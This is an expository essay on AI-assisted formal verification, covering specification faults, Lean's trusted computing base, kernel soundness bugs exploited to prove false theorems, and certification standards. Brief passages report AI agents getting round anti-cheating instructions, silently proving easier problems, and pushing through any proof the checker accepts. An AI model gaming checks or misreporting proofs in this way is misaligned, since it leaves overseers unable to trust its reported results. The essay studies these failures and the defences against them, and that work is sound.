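The work of finding invariants is moving from people to agents. In May 2026, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach reported in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* that AI could handle routine logic and simple arithmetic, but that people still had to find loop invariants. They based this on two completed proofs and some informal trials. By September, Microsoft's agents were writing the loop invariants for code translated with the same tool. The two teams used different AI systems, so the change may be due as much to the choice of system as to progress over those months.

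People still do most of the high-level design, though agents can now criticise one another's plans. While adapting the xv6 proof to a more realistic model of memory, one agent spent two days revising its design without solving the design's problems. The authors asked two other agents to review the plan. After about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, the first agent finished that part of the proof in about two hours. People had to notice the agent was stuck and bring in the reviewers, but they did not have to find the flaws in the plan.

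Agents waste some of their time trying to prove false statements. Category Labs found that agents could spend days on such a proof, yet find a counterexample immediately when someone asked for one. In *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026), an AI prover found a counterexample unprompted, refuting a statement that had looked obviously true to the engineers, who then added the missing limits. Asking for counterexamples first is easy to automate, so the need for this kind of supervision will probably shrink further.

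Guarding against cheating has become easier but is still necessary. Separate files and fixed rules prevent many tricks, and a tool can list every assumption a proof relies on. But Philipp's agent found a new way round its instructions, and Ho and colleagues still consider careful human review of the theorems essential.

AI saved the least human work on deciding what the final theorems should be and checking that they mean what people intend. For xv6, the definitions behind the console theorem fill 4,627 lines, about two-thirds the length of the kernel, excluding the standard description of the processor. About 3,000 of those lines describe the rest of the machine and could be reused for other software. The remaining 1,591 specify what each command may print, and anyone who wants to rely on the theorem has to read them or trust someone who has.

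## Who makes sure the specification is right?

A proof establishes only what its specification requires. Suppose someone weakens the postcondition of `Max`, the program that finds the largest number in an array, so that the result only has to be at least 0. Dafny then accepts this program:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures m >= 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

On [5, 3, 7] it returns 0. The proof is sound, so rechecking it would not reveal the problem. With this postcondition, Dafny would even reject the correct program, because the largest number in an array containing only −1 is −1, which is less than 0.

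### How a specification can be wrong

Some specifications contain no real requirement. Without the `ensures` line, the program could return any number. Others contain a requirement that is too weak, such as `m >= 0`. Both kinds are vacuous, because wrong programs also satisfy them.

A strong specification can also fail to match what the user wanted. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or only the numbers that appear once, which gives 1, 3, 4. An engineer who chooses the wrong reading can still specify it exactly and prove that a program meets that specification.

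A simple tool can detect a missing requirement. People can find a weak requirement by checking whether the specification allows an output they know is wrong. But only someone who knows what the user meant can notice that an exact specification describes the wrong thing.

One specification can combine several faults. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes an AI-written specification for a Java function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The precondition excluded valid characters such as "+", so the proof did not cover them. For a lower-case letter, the postcondition required only that the result be some capital letter, so a program that turned "b" into "Q" would have satisfied it. For a capital letter, it required nothing. OpenJML verified the function against this specification and reported no errors. An assumption that excluded the important cases also made the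 first crash-safety theorem for xv6 worthless.

### Verified programs with no postcondition

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined what "verified" meant in two systems that use AI to write programs proved to meet a specification. The first system writes programs in Dafny, then translates them into Python. The researchers rebuilt it from a paper by Li et al. (2025), using Claude Opus 4.7, and ran it ten times on each of the 164 short problems in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark.

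Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. Of those, 1.9 per cent had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification, 3.4 per cent had some other postcondition, and 94.7 per cent had none. On two other benchmarks, the shares that referred to a separate specification were 2.7 and 2.3 per cent.

Most of the programs were still right, but the evidence for that came from HumanEval's standard tests, which 92.6 per cent of all attempts passed. For a program with no postcondition, Dafny had proved little more than that it would stop without crashing.

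Vempaty and colleagues do not blame the system, which was not designed to state such requirements. Li et al. describe a task in which the result must equal that of a simple mathematical function, but the example prompt in their paper, which Vempaty and colleagues copied, has no postcondition. The prompt lists expected results for particular inputs. Dafny assumes these results during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues also caution that a specification without a reference to a separate definition is not necessarily empty. A postcondition such as `r == 2 * x` is meaningful without one, and a reference adds nothing if the definition is always true.

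Their own system avoids this problem by rejecting any proof whose postcondition does not refer to the separate specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48 per cent) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82 per cent) failed on another. Weak or mistaken specifications could explain these failures, but so could time limits, faulty tests or errors in translating Dafny into Rust. Vempaty and colleagues did not determine how many failures had each cause.

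The most common fault depends on what the AI has to write. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures by a small model trained to write Dafny specifications. The specification was too weak in 60 cases and trivial in only 4. Banning trivial specifications would therefore have removed few of that model's faults.

### Checking a postcondition by running it

The second set of Rust problems came from VeriContest, the benchmark on which Claude Opus 5.5 later proved every program correct when given the specifications. The benchmark also tests whether an AI can write the specification. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, check a postcondition roughly as follows:

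1. Run a program known to be correct on many inputs and record its outputs.
2. Make wrong outputs for the same inputs, for example by planting faults in the program.
3. Translate the postcondition into a program that takes an input and an output and answers yes or no.
4. Require it to accept every correct output and reject every wrong one.

For the input [5, 3, 7], a good postcondition for `Max` accepts 7 and rejects 0. The weakened one accepts both, so it fails. A typical VeriContest problem comes with about 270 correct outputs and 2,600 wrong ones. The translation worked for 85 per cent of the benchmark's own postconditions, and people reviewed the others, such as those about infinitely many values.

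Xie and colleagues also used this check on specifications that human experts had already reviewed, and it found 60 that were too weak. One was for a program that returns the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the value is absent, but the specification also allowed other negative numbers, such as −9 and −8. Even experts therefore cannot reliably check a specification by reading it, and a machine can find some of the faults they miss.

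Test failures understate how often specifications were wrong in the system built by Vempaty and colleagues. On the VeriContest problems, 1,316 of its programs had complete proofs and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of these (41 per cent) also had a specification that passed the benchmark's checks. So most of these programs worked, but their proofs had not established that they did what the problem asked for.

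### How well AI writes specifications

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 was the best of ten models tested on VeriContest. Given a description of a problem, it wrote correct code 97.5 per cent of the time and a correct specification 57.2 per cent of the time. It got the specification, code and proof all right for only 6.8 per cent of problems, mainly because it was poor at proofs. Vempaty and colleagues' system later scored 7.8 per cent on the problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, where GPT-5.5 had scored 5.5 per cent. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because the later system had more chances to repair its work.

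These totals are out of date now that Claude Opus 5.5 can prove all the programs. If proofs never failed and errors in code and specification were unrelated, GPT-5.5's scores on those two tasks would give a total of about 56 per cent, and the specification would be the main obstacle.

Scores for specifications have risen too. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) let AI agents revise their specifications using feedback from Verus. It tested the specifications partly on inputs that human competitors had devised to break one another's programs. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Verina, a set of 189 problems in Lean.

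| Benchmark | Model | Conditions | Correct specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriContest | Gemini 3.1 Pro | One attempt | 22.6% |
| VeriContest | GPT-5.5 | One attempt | 57.2% |
| Verus-SpecGym | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Agent with feedback | 77.8% |
| Verina | Claude Opus 5 | One attempt | 77.8% |
| Verina | Claude Opus 5 | One attempt, shown test cases | 86.2% |
| Verina | AuXSpec, 27 billion parameters | One attempt, shown test cases | 91.9% |

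The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the table doesn't measure progress precisely. But Gemini's two scores suggest that feedback helps a great deal. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 which tests had exposed the faults in four of its faulty specifications and asked it to retry, and it corrected all four.

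Wang and colleagues trained the last model in the table, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, partly by rewarding it when its postconditions gave the right answers on test cases. Without test cases in the prompt, its score on Verina rose from 7.2 to 84.5 per cent. Some of that gain probably came from writing better Lean rather than from better understanding. Still, AI quickly learned to write specifications once a machine could score them, as Wei's verifier's law predicts.

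A specification can pass the checks and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed 100 specifications that their trained models had written and that had passed, and found errors in 10, all in the conditions on valid inputs. Their method also has an AI write each postcondition in two forms, one easy to reason about and one a computer can run, and then proves that the two agree. In 9 of 300 problems, both forms contained the same misunderstanding, so the proof could not expose it.

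Using an AI judge is riskier than using tests. Agarwal and colleagues found that such a judge missed 26 per cent of the faulty specifications their tests caught.

The quality of a specification also depends on what the AI is shown when it writes it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a requirement together with an incorrect program. When the resulting specification wrongly accepted the program, the model had more often copied the program's mistake than written a specification too weak to rule it out. For the simplest group of programs, GPT-5.4-mini produced 17 specifications that copied the mistake and 12 that were too weak. The same problem occurs when an AI writes tests from faulty code. A team can reduce it by having the AI write the specification before any code exists.

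### The regress of intent

VeriContest checks each postcondition against the outputs of a reference program. Its developers trust that program because a competition site accepted it, and the site accepted it because it passed tests. Those tests are right if they match what the person who set the problem intended. Each check compares one statement of intent with another, until the last compares the tests with that person's unwritten intent.

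Lahiri therefore argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, similarly argues that a human must decide what question the verifier answers. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) adds that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. That is true if people stop testing the program, as they might once they are told it has been proved correct.

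The regress is a strong argument that intent must come from outside the proof, but it gives little reason to keep engineers. An engineer who writes a specification for a hospital has to infer what the doctors want from conversations, documents and reactions to early versions, and an AI can have access to all of these. The regress implies that someone must want something, but not that this person must be able to read a specification or that a human must translate what they want into one.

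Intent is also usually less definite than the argument implies. A person who asks for duplicates to be removed may never have considered the two readings. They then have to choose one when the question comes up, because they had no earlier intention to discover. Both engineers and AI can help by raising the question before the program is in use.

People do not have to settle every question from scratch, because internet standards, tax rules and existing programs already record many decisions. Lahiri describes 3DGen, which used AI to turn the written standards for 20 network data formats into formal specifications. Another tool then used those specifications to generate proved code for reading the formats. People had already made most of the decisions when they wrote the standards. But when users, companies and regulators want different things, someone with the authority to decide still has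 to choose.

### Reducing the task to questions

If only the user knows what a program should do, an AI can ask. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, generates several programs from the same request, looks for inputs that give different results, and shows the user one of these cases as a test. If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. By answering no, the user decides that the result should not repeat elements, and TiCoder discards the programs that repeat them.

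In one study, 15 professional developers correctly judged AI-written code as right or wrong 84 per cent of the time with TiCoder and 40 per cent of the time without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. Answering TiCoder's questions did not require reading code or logic, so a customer could have answered many of them.

TiCoder's questions can cover only differences between the programs it generates. If all the programs share an assumption, the user will not be asked about it. Generating enough alternatives also takes a lot of computation for large programs.

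Another approach is to look for bad results that a specification allows. Lahiri describes an AI-written specification for the same shared-elements problem that required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automatic check found that an empty result always satisfies it, even when the lists have elements in common. A user who saw that two identical lists could give an empty result would immediately recognise the mistake, even without knowing how to repair the formula.

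AI can also explain a specification in ordinary language. *claimcheck* (2026) has one AI model translate the formal statement back into English without access to the original requirement. A model then compares the translation with the requirement. On specifications and theorems in four languages, this method scored 8.2 to 9.8 percentage points higher than asking a model directly whether the formal statement matched the requirement. Giving the translating model the requirement lowered the score by up to 3 points, presumably because the model then tended to describe what the statement should have meant.

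*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that translating a statement into a formula and back is not always a reliable check. A translator might see a formula named `MaxCorrect` and write "the result is the largest number", even if the formula requires only that the result be at least 0. Jones (2026) also reports in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that models sometimes silently replace a problem with an easier one and prove that instead. He prefers models that show their reasoning, because he can see how they interpreted his question.

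### A simple program as the specification

Users can try out a specification if it is a program. Serbanuta and colleagues verified a Rust program that reverses the digits of a 32-bit integer and returns 0 if the reversed number is too large to store. Its specification is another short program, which reverses the digits using integers of unlimited size and then tests whether the result fits in 32 bits. A user can run the specification on 123 and check that it returns 321.

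This specification is about as complicated as the code, so reading it instead saves little work. Its main benefit is that it does not depend on the code's careful handling of overflow. It could still fail to match what users need. Since 0 reversed is also 0, a user who gets 0 cannot tell whether that is the answer or a sign that the answer was too large. A user who tried a few large numbers might notice this and ask for an error message instead.

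Computer scientists have long disagreed about specifications that can run. According to Wang and colleagues, supporters value being able to check these specifications by running them, while critics point out that specifications that can't run can express more and do not favour any particular method. Wang and colleagues have an AI write both forms and prove them equivalent, so users can try the one that runs while the more general one is kept for the proof.

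### How many questions can people answer?

These methods still need people, but can let them answer questions about examples, which is much easier than writing and reading specifications. The number of questions then becomes a problem. Suppose a description leaves 200 independent decisions open, and an AI guesses each one correctly 99 per cent of the time. It will get two wrong on average, and has only a 13 per cent chance of getting them all right. If it asks about all 200, the user may start agreeing without thinking, much as overloaded reviewers approve changes without comment.

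Ideally, an AI would ask the user only about decisions where it was unsure or where a mistake would do serious harm. Lahiri lists choosing these questions as an open problem because it requires estimating how many bugs each answer would prevent. If the AI could pick out 20 decisions that included both of its likely mistakes, the user could correct both while answering a tenth as many questions. But an AI that is confidently wrong about a decision will not ask about it.

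Some questions also need an expert. A shop owner can say whether a customer may return a sale item, but may not know what should happen if the payment succeeds but the connection fails before the shop records the order. An AI could explain the consequences of each choice in terms of lost orders and double charges. If it does this well, the owner can decide without an engineer. If it leaves out an important consequence, the owner probably would not notice, though an engineer might.

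### Requirements that people discover through use

People often don't know what they want from a program until they see it working. For example, users of binary search may not care which copy of a repeated value it finds until they need the first one. Before then, the specification would have had no obvious gap.

AI helps teams get the specification right by making prototypes faster to build. A team can build three versions of a booking page in a day and watch customers use them. The prototypes do not need proofs because their purpose is to find out what the specification should contain. But some requirements, such as what the system should do at the end of the tax year, take months to emerge however fast the team codes.

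Specifications therefore keep changing. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* contrasts this with mathematics, where someone repairing a proof is not allowed to change the theorem. Many changes to ordinary software, perhaps most, also change its formal specification, for example by altering the form of an output. When proofs take little effort to produce, such changes are easier to make, but someone still has to confirm that the new specification is right.

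Lahiri points out that most development modifies existing software, so the intent covers both the requested change and the current behaviour that should stay the same. A customer who asks for faster searches presumably wants the same results in the same order, even if nobody wrote that order down. An AI can compare the old and new versions and ask about every difference, but it cannot tell from the old code which behaviours users depend on and which are accidental.

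### Software with few exact properties

Much business software has few properties that anyone would want to prove. An online shop mostly displays pages, stores records and passes messages to other companies, such as a payment service. Its developers care whether customers find the checkout confusing, which no formula expresses. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would even mean for a machine-learning system or for code that responds to events in an unpredictable order.

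Even where an exact rule exists, it may be the wrong one. A published standard defines the form of an email address, so an AI could prove that an online shop's sign-up page accepts exactly the addresses the standard allows. But mail services do not follow the standard perfectly, and an address in the correct form may belong to nobody. Sending a message to the address is a better check than the proof, because the shop wants to reach the customer.

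However, business software contains some logic worth specifying. *When are formal proofs worth the effort?* (2020) argues that sets of if-then rules can be too complicated to hold in one's head but much easier to formalise than many mathematical objects. Rules about discounts, refunds or who may see a medical record are often like this. A shop could prove that the total refunded on an order never exceeds the amount paid, without specifying the rest of its website.

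Such partial specifications can be useful even without a proof. Lahiri reports that researchers ran AI-written postconditions as checks and caught one in eight of a collection of real bugs in large Java projects, leaving the rest to other methods. For the look of a page or the wording of an error message, the most direct evidence is still how users react.

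## What must still be trusted once a proof is accepted?

Even when the specification is right and the proof is complete, the proof holds for the running program only if several other things are also correct. Engineers call these the trusted computing base. In 2026, people and AI found faults in several parts of the trusted computing base of Lean, the proof assistant used for many recent AI-written proofs.

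### The layers beneath a proof

Suppose someone writes `Max`, the largest-number program, in Lean and proves it correct. The theorem is true, and means what people think, only if three things are in order:

- The theorem statement has to mean what its readers take it to mean.
- The axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof, must not contradict one another. Lean has three standard ones. One of them, for example, lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.
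- The proof kernel has to reject every invalid proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them.

A mathematician can stop there. Someone who wants to run `Max` relies on four more things:

- The compiler has to translate the program faithfully, because the theorem is about the Lean text and not the machine code.
- The runtime, which gives every Lean program its memory and its access to files, has to work.
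- The processor has to behave as the people who wrote the compiler assumed.
- The code around `Max` has to pass it the right array and use the answer properly.

Engineers can remove an item from this list, but usually by adding another. The developers of SampCert, a privacy library that Amazon uses, bypass Lean's compiler with their own translator. Lean's developers say that SampCert's developers now have to trust that translator instead. CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof, goes much further in reducing what must be trusted, but CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists what users still trust, including the model of the processor, the layout of memory, and the proof assistant HOL4 along with the computer it runs on.

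### 105 million runs against a proved library

lean-zip is the AI-written Lean version of the zlib compression library. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk at the University of Minnesota in March, summed up its status as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The theorem he meant concerns data that the library compresses and then decompresses.

In April the researcher Kiran Gopinathan gave a Claude agent the code and standard tools for finding memory faults, as he recounts in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He had removed the theorems and documentation because the agent might give up if it knew the code had been proved correct. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory fault in the library's own code.

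The theorem only partly explains the fuzzing results. Lean manages memory automatically and guards against reading outside an array, so even unproved Lean code should have few memory faults. The fuzzers also did not check the library's outputs, which are what the theorem is about.

The agent did find a memory fault in the runtime. When a Lean program requests *n* bytes, the runtime adds 24 for its own records. The sum has to fit in 64 bits, so if *n* is the largest possible number, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then sets aside only 23 bytes, and the program may write far beyond them. This is the same kind of error as the midpoint bug, but in C++ code that every Lean program relies on. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had it. No proof about lean-zip could have exposed the fault, because all such proofs assume that the runtime works.

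The agent also found a way to crash the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP files. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the parser tried to allocate that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file itself. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could therefore crash the program. The ordinary `unzip` program makes this check. Someone could have specified and proved that the parser does too, but nobody had written any theorems about the parser.

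### Bugs at the edge of the proof

Gopinathan compares the parser with a 2011 result. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang and three co-authors tested C compilers on huge numbers of random programs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof. They found bugs in CompCert's unproved front end but none in its proved optimisation stages.

They also found a fault in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. Some instructions have room for only a 16-bit number, but the description omitted this limit, so the compiler could produce a number that did not fit. The proof was valid for the processor as described. The next tool in the chain rejected the oversized number, so the mistake did no harm.

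In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for such faults systematically by reviewing and testing three research systems that keep shared data consistent across networked computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unproved code that connected the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

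Fonseca and colleagues then built a toolkit for testing these boundaries, which could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A team that has proved the core of a system can therefore still find many bugs through ordinary testing if it tests the places where proved and unproved code meet.

Amazon does this every night for Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. The production code is in Rust, but the proofs are about a separate Lean model roughly a tenth the size. Another of de Moura's talks, also called *Lean*, reports that Amazon compares the two programs on about 100 million random tests a night. This takes about 20 minutes of computing, at 5 microseconds per test for Lean and 7 for Rust. By the 3/*n* rule, a night without a mismatch supports a claim of at most three mismatches per 100 million inputs, but only for inputs like those the test program generates.

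### The Collatz "disproof"

A fault in the proof kernel is potentially worse than any of these, because it could make Lean accept a false theorem. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean accepted the disproof and detected no gaps in it.

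According to Lean's own *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on 28 July Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that is never true, and reported the bug. In Lean's logic, as in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction, so someone could have used the same bug to "prove" any program correct. Lean's developers submitted a fix one hour after the report, and the release notes *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) date the repaired version to the same day.

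The bug was in the kernel's code for handling new kinds of data, not in Lean's underlying logic, which was sound. A Lean user can define one kind of data inside another, such as a tree in which each branch holds a list of smaller trees. To check such a definition, the kernel first rewrites it in a simpler form. If part of the original definition was never used, the rewriting dropped it and the kernel never checked it. Code written in the normal way first passes through an earlier stage of Lean that catches a malformed part. The disproof avoided that stage by using a program running inside Lean to send its definition straight to the kernel.

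A second kernel should have caught this. Chris Bailey's nanoda, an independent Lean kernel written in Rust, checked the part of the disproof that the official kernel skipped. But a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof, because an unrelated bug let through the sort of expression that part contained. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and it was fixed a week before the report on the official kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report.

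Extra kernels protect better against honest mistakes than against attackers. An honest mistake gets through only if it happens to hit a bug in every kernel, and the chance of that falls very quickly with each kernel added. An attacker looks for the bugs on purpose, so extra kernels raise the cost of an attack only in proportion to their number. If finding a usable bug took $10,000 of AI time per kernel, getting past five unrelated kernels would cost about $50,000, plus the work of combining the bugs in one proof.

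Ordinary code could not trigger the kernel bug, so an honest project was unlikely to run into it. But the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. An AI agent that has to finish a proof may try anything that gets it accepted. The argument that an untrusted AI can write a trusted proof therefore depends on the kernel withstanding deliberate attack, which is harder than catching mistakes.

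### When compiled code disagrees with the proof

In September the security company Trail of Bits published what looked like a similar bug. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows Lean marking a few lines of code as a proof of the theorem, while Anthropic's genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines.

This time the fault was a mismatch between two versions of a Lean function, not an error in the proof kernel. Many Lean functions have both a mathematical definition, used in proofs, and a fast compiled version, used in running programs. For one function that extracts a piece of a text, the two gave different results when the requested position was extremely large. The piece was empty according to the definition, but the compiled version returned the whole text.

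Lean users can have a calculation in a proof done by compiled code, which is faster. Lean then adds the answer as a new axiom. Trail of Bits evaluated the same piece of text with and without compiled code and got contradictory answers. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Anyone who listed the theorem's axioms in Lean would have seen a fourth one beside the three standard ones, with a name that marks it as the result of compiled code.

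The list of axioms is enough of a safeguard for mathematics but is less useful for software, because it covers only what the proof relies on. Anyone who runs a compiled program also relies on the compiler and the compiled library functions. A programmer could have proved something about a program that uses this function, with only the standard axioms, and then run a compiled version that behaved differently. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch five days after the report.

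### Finding the bugs first

De Moura expects more kernel bugs. "This is going to keep happening," he said of the Collatz case, adding that AI is very good at exploiting such bugs (Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, security advisory).

The record since July supports him. Six days before the report on the Collatz disproof, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The August release notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list at least three more faults that could have let a false theorem through. In September, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) fixed three more faults that allowed a proof of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported them, using the company's internal models. The checker nanoda also accepted one of the three false proofs.

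One of those routes went through the runtime. Lean counts how many parts of a program are using each object in memory, so that it can reuse the memory when the count reaches zero. The count had 32 bits and could overflow, after which Lean could free an object still in use. The official kernel runs on the same runtime, so on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to get a false proof accepted. Kernels that did not use Lean's runtime were immune. A proof kernel's small size is therefore a slightly misleading measure of how much code it depends on.

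Searchers probably found so many bugs in three months because they have become much better at it, though the kernel could instead be getting worse. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents another kernel for Lean, names testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification as defences. It warns that testing is the least effective against this kind of bug, which tends to occur where the developer never thought of the possible error. AI has changed this by trying many odd cases that no developer would write a test for.

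Lean's developers are now strengthening all three defences. Lean comes with five kernels. Its manual describes two as verified and one as partially verified. For a proof from an untrusted source, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. Like the rules that Serbanuta and colleagues used, comparator requires the theorem statement to be unchanged and the proof to use only permitted axioms. It also builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where malicious code can't do damage. In its strictest mode, several independently written kernels check the proof.

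Comparator would have rejected the Trail of Bits proof because of the fourth axiom, but it would not have stopped the July kernel bug if the official kernel was the only one in use. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, plans to make such checks routine for all users by February 2027 and to keep working with AI research teams that have access to unreleased models.

Anyone can also enter a kernel in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site. In late November it had 36 entries, written in languages as different as Rust, Haskell and COBOL, and tested them on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, but several other entries accepted at least one. A perfect score shows that a kernel resists known tricks, but it is only weak evidence that the kernel would resist new ones.

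Some of the 36 entries are also variants of the same program, so there are fewer independent kernels than the count suggests. The arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean, the kernel from the 2024 paper, derives directly from the official one and probably shares some of its bugs. The July bug affected both. Independence matters for kernels as it does for AI reviewers, but it is easier to achieve for kernels because programmers can work from the rules of the logic instead of someone else's code.

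Even if someone has proved a kernel correct, we still have to trust whatever kernel checks that proof, as well as the consistency of Lean's logic. The proof can only show that the kernel follows the rules of that logic, and Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Mathematicians have shown that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory with some strong extra axioms is, and few of them worry about that assumption.

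Kernel bugs are also easier to recover from than mistakes in review, because people can recheck every old proof once they have repaired the kernel. Brossard points out that anyone who used Lean proofs as evidence for a security certificate would need to recheck them. Rechecking takes little computation. In the arena, the official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time to check Lean's main library of mathematics, and the fastest entry took about one minute.

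### Can a proof be about a machine?

Long before Lean, people worried that nobody could trust a machine's verdict. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other people have read the proof, discussed it and used the result in their own work. They thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to do this. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED".

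That would be 67 lines of proof for every line of code. The xv6 proof has about 240, and it is hard to imagine anyone reading it all. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on program proofs, replied in 1979 that people do not decide whether a theorem is correct by holding an election. But De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were asking why people should believe a proof is correct, and a long proof that nobody has checked gives them little reason to.

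Proof kernels provide a better answer. Many people have read the official Lean kernel, written their own versions and tried to break it, and every Lean proof benefits from their work. The social process now applies to the checker, but not to the theorem statement. Thousands of people care whether Lean's kernel is sound, but perhaps only two or three will ever read the specification of one company's refund system, so the 1979 argument still applies to that specification.

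Fetzer (1988) raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He argued that a proof can be conclusive about a program as an abstract text, but that only observation can support a claim about what a physical machine does when it runs the program. Ten researchers in the field protested in the same journal that nobody claimed an absolute guarantee about hardware. The logician Jon Barwise wrote in 1989 that all applied mathematics has this gap, and that the mistake is to confuse a model with the thing it describes. An engineer's calculations for a bridge are likewise worth doing even though they assume that the steel has its rated strength.

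Fetzer was right about the gap, and Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack on ordinary processors disclosed in January 2018, showed that it matters. To save time, these processors carry out some instructions before it is clear whether they are needed, which leaves traces in the timing of later instructions. Attackers could use those traces to read protected memory. A proof that one program cannot read another's data would not have ruled out these attacks if its model of the processor left out timing. But a written model can also be better than a machine for finding faults, as when the xv6 proof exposed one that tests on an emulator had missed.

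### Where people still have to decide

More machine checking would help with every layer, but some also involve choices that no check can make:

| Layer | What more machine checking can do | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem statement | Find weak or empty conditions | Whether it is what they want |
| Axioms | List them and reject any extra ones | Which ones to allow, usually once |
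| Proof kernel | Compare kernels and attack them with AI | How many kernels to require |
| Compiler and runtime | Fuzz them, compare versions, prove parts correct | How much speed to give up for safety |
| Processor | Compare the model with real chips | Which physical effects to include |
| Neighbouring code | Fuzz it and extend the proof to it | Where the proof may stop |

Checking the kernel, compiler and runtime requires the least judgement about any particular program. Everyone agrees that a kernel should reject false proofs and a compiler should preserve a program's meaning, so AI can search for violations without asking anyone what they want. Specialists may still have to fix the violations AI finds, but an engineer who uses Lean for an online shop does not need to study its kernel.

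Which physical effects to model depends on what the software is for. Radiation, for example, occasionally flips a bit in a computer's memory. The owner of a photo-sharing site can ignore this, but the designers of a satellite have to account for it. An AI could estimate how often it would happen and what would go wrong, but someone would still have to decide how much extra weight or money a lower risk is worth.

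People most easily overlook the limits of what a proof covers, because a complete proof of one part can make the whole program look safe. In lean-zip, the unproved parser read files from untrusted sources, so it was more exposed to attack than the code behind it. An AI could have pointed this out before anyone wrote a theorem if the developers had asked it which inputs an attacker controls.

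## Who answers when the software fails?

When software injures someone, a court needs a person or company it can order to pay compensation. If lives depend on the software, a regulator also wants evidence that it is safe before anyone uses it. The law and the main safety standards make somebody responsible in both cases, but they rarely require a person to read the code.

### Independent checking in aircraft software

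DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the usual standard for software in aircraft. It sets objectives that depend on how much harm a failure could do. For some of these, someone other than the developer must do the verification. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to the industry, gives these totals:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Requiring independence |
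|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The independent checker is normally a person. According to *DAL A*, an online reference article on the standard, an automated tool can sometimes replace that person if the company first "qualifies" the tool by showing that it is fit for the job.

In the United States, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as an acceptable way, though not the only one, to show that software meets the safety rules. A company that chooses it must carry out the planned checks, produce the evidence and show any of it to the regulator on request. The company applying for approval therefore answers for the evidence, whoever or whatever produced it.

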